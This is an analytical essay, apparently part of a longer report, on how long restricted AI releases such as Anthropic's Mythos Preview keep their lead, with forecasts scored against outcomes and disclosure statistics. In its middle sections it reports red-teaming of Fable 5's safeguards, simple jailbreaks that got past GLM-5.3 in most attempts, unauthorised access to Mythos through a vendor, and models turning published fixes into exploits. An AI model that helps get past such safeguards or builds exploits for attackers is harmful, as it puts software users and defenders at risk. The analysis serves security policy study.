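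Anthropic was more worried about the model's ability to exploit flaws. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so these were not complete attacks on the browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning, which suggests that it could help unskilled attackers. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's ability to develop exploits one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

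The case for waiting relied on a lag before similar capabilities spread. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", and Carlini and colleagues wanted defenders to start securing the most important systems before that happened. Anthropic also lacked safeguards that could reliably block dangerous requests. It planned to test new ones on a weaker model and eventually offer models of this class to everyone, but it set no date. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the decision to restrict access did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The restriction was therefore at Anthropic's discretion, with no existing rule for when it should end.

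Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free usage ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so the programme could also bring in revenue.

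### Forecasts about rival laboratories

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave the first numerical forecast on launch day. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) paraphrased him as expecting other AI companies to release similar models in "as soon as six months or as far out as 18". An update to the article reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model. Graham also said Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, so it is hard to know how much sooner the public would have had it without the staged release.

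Jack Clark, who defended OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic, expected a shorter lag. He told a conference on 13 April, "This is not a special model", and predicted "other systems just like this in a few months from other companies", according to Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 ten days later, on 23 April. AISI ran the same kinds of tests on it as on Mythos Preview. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the hardest short tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. It also became the second model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in two of ten attempts. The Decoder called the two models on par. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took the result as a sign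 that the recent gains were not limited to one model family.

Later tests showed a wider gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 than early comparisons had. Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum, and that others used an early internal version of Mythos Preview. Glasswing partners had received a stronger version. AISI later tested a newer version, which completed the company attack in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on industrial control systems in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Epoch AI estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

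GPT-5.5 was therefore close to Mythos Preview but not its equal, and how accurate the forecasts were depends on whether it counts as having caught up. A stricter standard would require a rival to outscore the April version of Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had done so by October, though an earlier model may have done so first.

On 5 May, Dario Amodei said he "would guess" that other laboratories were about one to three months behind (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question about whether the AI cyber*). OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 by then. That release fits his estimate if the lag is measured from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, since GPT-5.5 came out 58 days later.

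| Forecast | Wording | If GPT-5.5 counts | On the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham, 7 April | "as soon as six months or as far out as 18" | Much too long | Lower end about right |
| Clark, 13 April | "in a few months" | Too long | Roughly right |
| Amodei, 5 May | "about one to three months behind" | Right, counting from internal use | Probably too short |

The wording for Graham and Amodei comes from journalists' paraphrases, so small differences in phrasing may not be theirs.

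Most outsiders also expected a longer lag than 16 days. The Council on Foreign Relations repeated a report that OpenAI was "about six months behind". BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* described comparable capabilities at other developers as likely within three to 12 months. Two commentators were closer, though neither gave a number of his own. A writer in War on the Rocks called Anthropic's range of six to 18 months "an optimistic upper bound". Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told Fortune (2026) on 10 April that others could replicate the results "if not already, at least very soon".

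The restriction can hardly have delayed OpenAI, which was already finalising its own model when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Just Security reports that at least one group got around the restriction, gaining unauthorised access to the model through one of Anthropic's vendors. This was less serious than a leak of the model's parameters would have been, because Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

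### Forecasts about open-weight and Chinese models

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook now at the security company Corridor, made the most specific early forecast about open models. On launch day he told Platformer (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*) that the world had "something like six months before the open-weight models catch up" in bug finding. He added that every ransomware gang would then be able to find flaws and weaponize them without leaving traces for the police.

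Clark said that Chinese open-weight models would follow "a year to a year and a half later", after other companies had caught up. Taken literally, this means mid-2027 at the earliest. But Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) reported the same remarks as a prediction that such models would exist within a year and a half, which would be correct if they arrived at any time before October 2027.

Fortune (2026) reported on 17 April that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought leading Chinese models trailed American ones by roughly six months. He was estimating the gap in general ability, not predicting when anyone would match Mythos Preview.

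Amodei's estimate for Chinese models matters most, because he based a deadline on it. On 5 May he said they were "maybe six to 12 months behind". PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* also quotes his conclusion that "we have roughly that amount of time to fix all these vulnerabilities". That doesn't follow, because part of the lead had already passed. Anthropic had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for ten weeks, so a competitor six months behind would catch up in just under four months, and one 12 months behind in just under ten. Even counting from the April announcement, defenders had a month less than he told them.

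Two later estimates were similar. On 22 May, the security company Flare wrote in *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity* (2026) that an open-weight model at the level of Mythos was likely "within 6-18 months". On 7 June, Nickel and Miller wrote in *‘It’s a hurricane warning’* (2026) that the United States had "at most six to 12 months" before China could compete with the new models.

Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported on 8 June that some open-source models were finding bugs at a similar level to Mythos. GLM-5.2 was the strongest Chinese candidate for parity with Mythos that month, but in AISI's tests it matched only closed models from before Mythos Preview. Kimi K3, in July, was also far behind the leading American models at building exploits.

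These tests mostly measured attacks, though, while the June claim was about finding bugs. Epoch AI knew of no public test of finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. By June, an open model may therefore have been close to Mythos Preview at finding some kinds of flaws but still well behind it at exploiting them.

GLM-5.3, released in mid-August, was a much stronger candidate. If Anthropic's researchers were right to say in September that abilities like those of Mythos Preview had arrived, the lag was about four months. Anthropic has commercial and political reasons to warn about Chinese models, but the statement also meant that its chief executive and co-founder had predicted too long a lag. On Epoch AI's index, no open model had matched Mythos Preview by late October, so by that measure the lag was more than six months. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1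 Pro in November, but its high general score doesn't show how well it finds or exploits flaws. As of early December 2026, whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview depends on the test.

| Forecast | Which models | If GLM-5.3 counts | On Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamos, 7 April: "something like six months" | Open-weight, at finding bugs | Slightly too long | Not a fair test, since the index mostly measures exploits |
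| Clark, 13 April: "a year to a year and a half later" | Chinese open-weight | Much too long if taken literally | Undecided |
| Bengio, 17 April: "roughly six months" | Chinese, in general ability | Slightly too long, if applied to Mythos | Too short, if applied to Mythos |
| Amodei, 5 May: "maybe six to 12 months behind" | Chinese | Too long, counting from May | Undecided |
| Flare, 22 May: "within 6-18 months" | Open-weight | Too long | Undecided |
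| Nickel and Miller, 7 June: "at most six to 12 months" | China | Right | Undecided |

Stamos made the most useful forecast because he specified the actor, the skill and a fairly precise duration, and his estimate falls between the two measured lags. None of these forecasters gave a numerical probability.

### The argument that Anthropic overstated the danger

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from curl, a data-transfer program that many other programs depend on. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, according to Epoch AI. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems better than the earlier tools had. The security startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, although recognising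 a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

Spending may also explain part of the programme's success. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations, and the count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations were searching much harder, partly with Anthropic's free credits, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

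Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that AISI did not find that Mythos Preview could reliably attack well-defended networks on its own. Critics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 had gone on sale without causing a catastrophe. Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3* cites the writer Ramez Naam as finding that Mythos Preview was a jump for Anthropic but not for the industry as a whole.

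Naam was measuring general ability, but Epoch AI's cyber index shows a jump. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, while its advantage in finding flaws was unclear. It also raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which saves human reviewers time. The advance in building exploits addresses part of the criticism from curl, because a tool can be little better at finding flaws in one heavily checked program and still be much better at turning flaws into attacks.

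Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, doubts that a company would give up income from a model that cost over a billion dollars to train just to attract attention. This is reasonable, but Anthropic gave up less income than this suggests, since it planned to charge Glasswing partners after their free credits ran out and had a public version on sale within about two months. Fox argues more convincingly that critics who call a capability old because another model had it four months earlier are conceding how quickly such capabilities advance.

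Defenders did not need Mythos Preview to start looking for flaws, as Carlini and colleagues told them. The team reported finding serious flaws almost everywhere they looked with the public Opus 4.6, and thought many organisations could find hundreds by doing the same. The restriction was more useful for keeping a model that was good at building exploits away from unskilled attackers than for helping defenders find flaws.

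### Fable 5, two months later

On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. It also released a restricted-access version to Glasswing partners, Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model without Fable 5's additional safeguards. Separate AI systems check requests to Fable 5 for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or attempts to distil the model, and pass suspicious ones to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

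Anthropic said these safeguards stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on its cyber tests, but nobody tried to bypass them in that experiment. It also paid outsiders to attack the safeguards. In over 1,000 hours they did not find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic accepted that someone would probably get past the safeguards and began keeping customers' traffic for 30 days to help detect such attacks.

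Anthropic gave its safeguards as the reason for the release. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". This is consistent with what Anthropic had promised in April. But 18 days before the release, Anthropic had written in the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came in those 18 days and how much from finishing tests already under way.

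Anthropic did not say that rivals had caught up, so the lag forecasts played no stated part in the timing of the public release. Anthropic had used them to explain why defenders should hurry, while the public release depended on its safeguards. Competition may still have influenced the timing. GPT-5.5 had been on sale since April, and Nolan notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the release, but neither fact shows why the company chose 9 June.

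The release opened the model's general abilities to the public, but Anthropic still reserved its hacking abilities for vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Anthropic had no clear timeline for widening access to Mythos 5. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals and moved Glasswing members into one of them. OpenAI had a similar system and restricted another specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, in November.

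The US government interrupted this arrangement after three days, on 12 June, by ordering Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not check nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The government lifted it on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Defenders who had upgraded to Mythos 5 had lost access to it for 19 days because of a measure meant to keep the models from adversaries. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

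### What defenders fixed

Companies that could repair their own software got the most from the early access. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. One release from the network security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times the usual number of patches. By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the programme later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

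Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, was harder to fix. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. The scan found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were high or critical. If the 62.4% rate held for the rest, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be high or critical.

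*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records how many of the flaws had been reported to maintainers by 22 May. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a later count by the security firm VulnCheck, from its critical review of Anthropic's public ledger.

| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Of these, fixed | Share fixed |
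|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| November | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

The November total combines 217 flaws marked as fixed with 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported. If the two counts are comparable, maintainers fixed about 120 flaws in six months while Anthropic reported nearly 3,500 more. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take about 20 years.

The true position is probably better than that. Anthropic said in May that it was missing some fixes because maintainers don't always announce them, and many of the reports were then less than 90 days old. Maintainers had also fixed a higher share of the serious flaws than of flaws overall, 75 of the 530 they knew about. But the age of the reports doesn't explain why flaws reported in May were still open in November. Anthropic had said the main problem was that people could not check, report and repair flaws as fast as the model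 found them, so a longer lead over rivals helps only if defenders have time to use it. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Schneier (2026), a security expert, found the low number of fixes suspicious. He wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had a good reason not to describe flaws that attackers could still use. For some of them, it published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a document that let outsiders check later that Anthropic already had it. The hashes can eventually confirm when Anthropic found those flaws, but Schneier could not use them in June to judge how serious the thousands of others were.

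Anthropic's business customers also used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over 20 times as many as the open-source maintainers had fixed by then. The customers were mostly repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. This suggests that early access to the strongest model mattered less than having staff who could act on the results.

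Like GLM-5.3, Mythos Preview could turn published fixes into attacks. In Anthropic tests that Axios reported in June, it built working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox fixes. It also produced eight exploits for flaws in the core of an operating system, the slowest taking about 5.7 hours. JPMorgan's head, Jamie Dimon, said companies used to have a week or two to install a fix and now needed to do it in minutes. Organisations often take longer because they have to test an update or shut a system down to install it.

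### The disclosures of October 2026

The number of serious flaws disclosed rose sharply in October. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 that month, more than in any previous full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, published emergency fixes for two critical flaws.

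The PHP flaws are useful evidence about the lag because researchers reported them after audits with models from OpenAI and Google (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). By then, defenders outside Glasswing could find critical flaws in some of the world's most widely used software without Anthropic's model, and attackers with similar tools might have found them too.

News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared attackers would exploit the flaws before they were fixed. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation. The quick response probably helped, though nobody knows how many capable attackers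 were trying.

Other figures are mixed on whether defenders kept up. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that over 100,000 software flaws were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that attackers were still exploiting about 1.4% of known flaws. Because that share held steady while the number of flaws more than doubled, attackers were exploiting more than twice as many flaws.

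## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Every lag below runs from the developer's public announcement. "Private" means that a rival had an equal that outsiders could not use.

| Case | Forecast of the lag | Numerical? | Lag to a rival | Lag to a downloadable equivalent | What ended exclusivity | Section |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoCo, 2016 | None known | – | 6 months for the idea; for equal quality, unknown | Unknown | Lyrebird, for the idea | Voice cloning |
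| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI: few would publish a copy at first. Howard: at least a couple of months. Zelikman: a few months | Only Howard's, and only a minimum | Under 6 months, private; exact date unknown | About 6 months | Two students' copy | GPT-2 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | None known | – | 7 months private, 14 for a service | 23 months on request, 25 for anyone | Rivals' own models | GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 |
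| DALL-E 2, 2022 | Brundage: others were catching up | No | At most 47 days private, 3 months for a service | 138 days, or 133 with the leak | Imagen, then Midjourney and Stable Diffusion | DALL-E 2, Imagen and Sora |
| Imagen, 2022 | None known | – | None; DALL-E 2 came first | 91 days, if Stable Diffusion counts | Never exclusive | DALL-E 2, Imagen and Sora |
| VALL-E, 2023 | None known | – | Under 3 weeks for a service of unknown relative quality, 5 months private | Unknown | ElevenLabs or Voicebox | Voice cloning |
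| LLaMA, 2023 | None known | – | None; stronger models existed | 7 days | Leak | GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Altman: hopeless for small teams. Schmidt: open models 18 to 24 months behind. Cottier, in 2022: a shared equal within 12 months | Schmidt's and Cottier's | At most 9 months private, 11 for a service | 13 to 16 months | Gemini Ultra, then open models | GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 |
| Voicebox, 2023 | None known | – | Unknown | About 16 months | Unknown | Voice cloning |
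| Sora, 2024 | None known | – | 4 to 7 months | 292 to 376 days | Kling and other generators | DALL-E 2, Imagen and Sora |
| Voice Engine, 2024 | OpenAI: others might deploy it anyway | No | None; ElevenLabs was 14 months earlier | None, if earlier free tools count | Never exclusive | Voice cloning |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Wankowicz and colleagues: months of effort. OpenFold team: its own copy by the end of 2024 | Only OpenFold's | 4 months | 4 months for academics, 6 for companies, at least 21 on a strict standard | HelixFold3 and Chai-1 | AlphaFold 3 |
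| o1, 2024 | Cottier's 12 months again | Yes | 2 months for o1-preview, 4 for o1 | Under 3 months for o1-preview's mathematics, 4 for o1 | DeepSeek's models | GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | On rivals, in months: Graham 6–18, Clark "a few", Amodei 1–3, Council on Foreign Relations about 6, BISI 3–12. On open or Chinese models: Stamos about 6, Clark 12–18, Amodei 6–12, Flare 6–18, Nickel and Miller at most 6–12 | 9 of 10 | 16 days, or up to 6 months on a strict standard | 4 months if GLM-5.3 counts, otherwise over 6 | GPT-5.5, if it counts | Claude Mythos Preview |

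### How the forecasts did

Before 2026, none of these developers published a number for how long its own lead would last. Including those by outsiders, 12 forecasts in the table are precise enough to score, because they give an upper limit and a recognisable kind of competitor. One is by Schmidt, one by Cottier and one by the OpenFold team, and the other nine are about Mythos Preview. Only Cottier attached a probability. Other numerical guesses are not precise enough to score. For example, Schmidt also made one about China, but he never specified how to measure the lead.

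The direction of the errors depends mostly on what counts as matching Mythos Preview. If GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.3 count, eight of the 12 predicted lags were too long, two were too short and two were right. If matching requires a higher score on Epoch AI's cyber index, one was too long, three were too short, three were about right and five can't be judged yet.

Both standards have some support. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* found Mythos Preview essentially tied with GPT-5.5 on every comparable cyber test, and at most a few weeks ahead of the trend. Epoch AI found a larger lead, but much of it comes from big jumps on a few tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

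It is also unclear whether people predict rival laboratories better than open-weight models. On the looser standard, one of four forecasts about rivals was right, and one of eight about open or Chinese models. The misses on rivals were proportionally larger. Graham's shortest estimate was six months, but GPT-5.5 took 16 days. Stamos expected about six months, and GLM-5.3 took four months. On the stricter standard, the forecasts about rivals did fairly well, but most of those about open models can't be judged yet. Nine of the 12 forecasts concern a single model, so they are closer to nine opinions about one event than to nine separate tests.

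An open-weight equivalent is harder to police than a rival's hosted service, and its safeguards may also be weaker. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards, although Anthropic was comparing a competitor's product with its own.

Some of the forecasts began as statements about the present. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* defines a backward-looking gap as how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Amodei's "six to 12 months behind" was backward-looking. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported another backward-looking estimate in June, when David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser,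 said the United States had a six- to nine-month lead over China. The lags in the table are forward-looking. The two gaps are equal only if the follower now takes as long to cover the same ground as the leader did.

It is also easy to score a forecast against the wrong skill. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) observed that Moonshot released Kimi K3, a rival to the leading American models on key benchmarks, only ten weeks after Amodei's estimate. But that estimate was about the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Six days later, Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 was far behind the top American models at building exploits. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the test supplies a known flaw and measures whether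 the model can attack it, so it does not measure another part of the skill, which is finding flaws.

### Why some lags were short and others long

Models that cost more to train often take longer to copy. GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, and the public couldn't download an equivalent model for two years. Stable Diffusion cost $600,000 to train and appeared within five months of DALL-E 2. By those figures, GPT-3 cost 20 times as much to train as Stable Diffusion. Cottier's rough estimate was 36 times, with a factor of six attributed to newer chips. GPT-2 doesn't fit this pattern. Its copy cost only about $50,000 but took longer to reach the public than Stable Diffusion or DeepSeek-R1 did.

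Publishing the method probably shortened the lag for AlphaFold 3, since nobody is known to have matched the model's early results until DeepMind explained how it worked. Publishing GPT-3's settings had a modest effect. Rethink Priorities estimates that knowing all of them saves an imitator about 8% of the computing cost, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%, and that it saved EleutherAI about a month. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, yet a downloadable model matched it after a shorter lag than for GPT-3.

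Sometimes rivals mainly need to know that something works, as Google and DeepMind did with GPT-3. But OpenAI's announcement of DALL-E 2 can't have helped Google much, because Google was already developing Imagen.

The number of teams close behind explains DALL-E 2's short lead well, since Google, Midjourney and Stability AI were all building image generators at the time. It doesn't explain why GPT-3 went so long without a downloadable equivalent, since several teams had similar models by then but didn't release the parameters.

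GPT-2 stayed off the internet for six months because the teams that could copy it held back. In August 2019 OpenAI concluded from their behaviour that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Gokaslan and Cohen published their copy before the month ended. Gokaslan criticised OpenAI's delay to Shevlane and Dafoe, saying it was much longer than the month or so that people who find software flaws often wait before publishing. Clark (2024), in issue 375 of his newsletter *Import AI*, suspects that fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply released it, because some replicated it to prove the company wrong. In contrast to the GPT-2 case, Google's restraint with Imagen gained little time because Stability AI did not hold back.

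A leak ended Meta's control of LLaMA within a week. The Stable Diffusion leak brought public access forward by only five days, because Stability AI was about to publish the model anyway.

Stanford researchers used distillation to imitate an OpenAI chatbot cheaply, but distillation is a poor explanation for the copies of AlphaFold 3. Their developers had the published method to follow, and the daily limit on DeepMind's website left them few outputs to train on.

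SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, combines several of these causes into a cycle. A leading laboratory makes an advance, others work out how it did so, partly through distillation, and the gap closes. SemiAnalysis finds that open models take half as long to catch up with each generation. The lags in the table roughly fit this pattern up to o1, with 25 months for GPT-3, 13 to 16 for GPT-4 and four for o1. Another halving would give two months, but an open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview took at least four. Either the trend has stopped or Mythos Preview's cyber skills don't count as a new generation.

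None of these causes fits every case. The public lag can be split into the time until somebody can build an equal model and the further time until somebody who can is willing to share it. Some developers could match GPT-2 and GPT-3 early, but it took longer for one to be willing to share an equal, while DeepSeek was already willing when it matched o1. Cost, published methods and the news that something works mainly affect the first period. The second ends once a single capable developer decides to share, which depends on business models and personal convictions that are harder to forecast.

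### Whether spreading a capability helps attackers or defenders

Even an accurate lag forecast isn't enough to determine whether delay improves security. Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much publication helps attackers and defenders. For attackers, this depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. For defenders, it depends on the same two factors and on how many people would work on a defence once they knew of the problem, whether an effective defence exists, and how much it would cost to get it to everyone exposed.

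Publishing research most helps people who are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into the zone depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight helps strong groups that had nearly reached it themselves, code helps weaker groups, and trained parameters help those who can't afford the training. Most developers in the table announced their results but withheld the parameters, and several also described their methods. They therefore helped well-funded rivals more than they helped small organisations, whether those organisations meant to attack or defend.

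Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against judging a restriction only by whether it stops the most capable attacker. A state may be able to build its own text generator, but many other attackers cannot, so the restriction can still reduce harm overall. In 2020 they tentatively argued that publishing AI research is more likely to harm security than publishing software flaws is. AI misuse often exploits social habits, and a software patch can't fix people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. Detection also has limits. When the Grover team removed the generated articles that its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Catching cloned voices on the telephone might require monitoring ordinary calls.

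The voice-cloning cases support this half of Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison, because two large British banks still accepted cloned voices long after journalists had shown the danger. The Mythos Preview case weakens the other half, that software is relatively easy to defend. Mozilla repaired Firefox quickly, but maintainers of open-source software fixed few of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, which Shevlane and Dafoe call transferability. For example, AI models turned published Firefox fixes into attacks.

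### Catching up and causing harm are separate events

Forecasters can correctly predict when others will catch up but misjudge when harm will follow. OpenAI was about right that few organisations would publish a copy of GPT-2 at first, but its fears of misuse were premature. Clark writes that every malicious use OpenAI listed in 2019 eventually happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and so far with less effect than he had expected. He thinks the most disruptive use has been one OpenAI did not list, generating low-grade content to make money.

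Clark gives two main reasons for the mistake. OpenAI had asked what an evil version of itself would do with GPT-2, but few organisations have comparable skills. Misuse also grew only once products such as ChatGPT had made the technology very easy to use. By November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues already judged threats from less skilled groups to be less immediate than they had first thought. They expected a simple public interface to change that, but found it hard to predict when.

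He concludes more broadly that people who forecast AI risks have a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of harms. He considers this a serious problem when they use such forecasts to justify policy. Two years later he predicted how soon others would match Mythos Preview, which is easier to forecast. Developers' progress is fairly steady and outsiders can measure it, whereas harm also depends on what criminals want, what else they could use and how well their targets defend themselves.

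Harm does not always come later than people fear. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* recalls that many people expected disinformation to make open models unacceptably dangerous somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4. That threat had other bottlenecks, but open image generators did make it easy to produce fake sexual images of people without their consent. OpenAI's warning about voice cloning in an election year came after the New Hampshire robocall.

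A
 period of restricted release without visible misuse is hard to interpret, because the restriction may have worked or the model may not yet have been useful to criminals. The lack of a cyber catastrophe after GPT-5.5 went on sale is some evidence against the most alarming predictions of harm, but it is not evidence for or against the forecasts of when OpenAI would catch up.

### When a short window is enough

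A forecast can be far too long and the window still worth having. If a substitute arrives after four months instead of 12, defenders can use the four. Commey requires that they have their protection in place before an adversary obtains a substitute and before the developer's own wider release. If the developer sets no release date, and each of the other two events has a constant chance of happening each month, the probability that defenders finish first is

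*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*),

where *μ* is the rate at which defenders deploy protection and *λ* is the rate at which adversaries obtain substitutes. Suppose a company with its own security staff needs one month on average and a volunteer project needs 12.

| Average time to a substitute | Company finishes first | Volunteer project finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 92% | 50% |
| 4 months | 80% | 25% |

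These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. In this example, mistaking a four-month lag for a 12-month one matters little to a fast defender but halves a slow defender's chances. Mozilla could make good use of a short window, but whether Anthropic's staff were right about the lag matters much more for software that depends on a few volunteers. Extra time achieves little when nobody uses it, as with the banks that kept their voice checks.

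### The commercial value of a long lead

Developers have a financial reason to exaggerate their leads. In July 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Axios noted that their valuations depended on frontier AI remaining scarce. At the time, Chinese open-weight models were the five most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering software developers hundreds of AI models. A company that says nobody will match its model for a year is reassuring investors as well as warning defenders. Clark recalls that some people were similarly suspicious in 2019, dismissing GPT-2's partial release as "weird marketing for a trinket".

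Commey puts the conflict of interest into a formula. A private laboratory chooses the policy that maximises

profit − *χ* × harm,

where *χ* is the share of the harm that the laboratory itself bears. If *χ* is 0.1, it counts all of its revenue but only $10 million of every $100 million in damage. Depending on which is more profitable, such a laboratory may keep a restriction after its security value has gone or release a model too early.

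The forecasts don't show a clear commercial bias. OpenAI gave no figure for GPT-2 or Voice Engine, and Brundage described rivals as already catching up with DALL-E 2. At Anthropic, Clark and Amodei played down the company's advantage over American competitors. By the looser standard, several outsiders also predicted too long a lag, so commercial bias isn't needed to explain that error.

A short lead can also be useful to a developer. It gave OpenAI a reason to launch DALL-E 2 and Anthropic a reason to urge defenders to act quickly, and a narrow lead over China makes Amodei's case for export controls more urgent. To correct for self-interest, readers therefore have to ask what the company wanted at the time and whether its claim was specific enough to prove wrong, rather than subtract a few months from every company's estimate.

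## How a laboratory can set a release window

The formula *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) gives the probability that defenders finish before an adversary gets a substitute, but it leaves out the developer's own release. Commey's full formula adds a release date, so a laboratory can use it to check a proposed window before committing to it.

### The chance that protection comes first

Suppose a laboratory gives selected defenders a model today and releases it to everyone after a time *τ* (the Greek letter tau). Access alone protects nobody, because the defenders still have to find flaws, write and test fixes, and install them. In Commey's model, the chance that they finish before both the adversary's substitute and the public release is

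*P* = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

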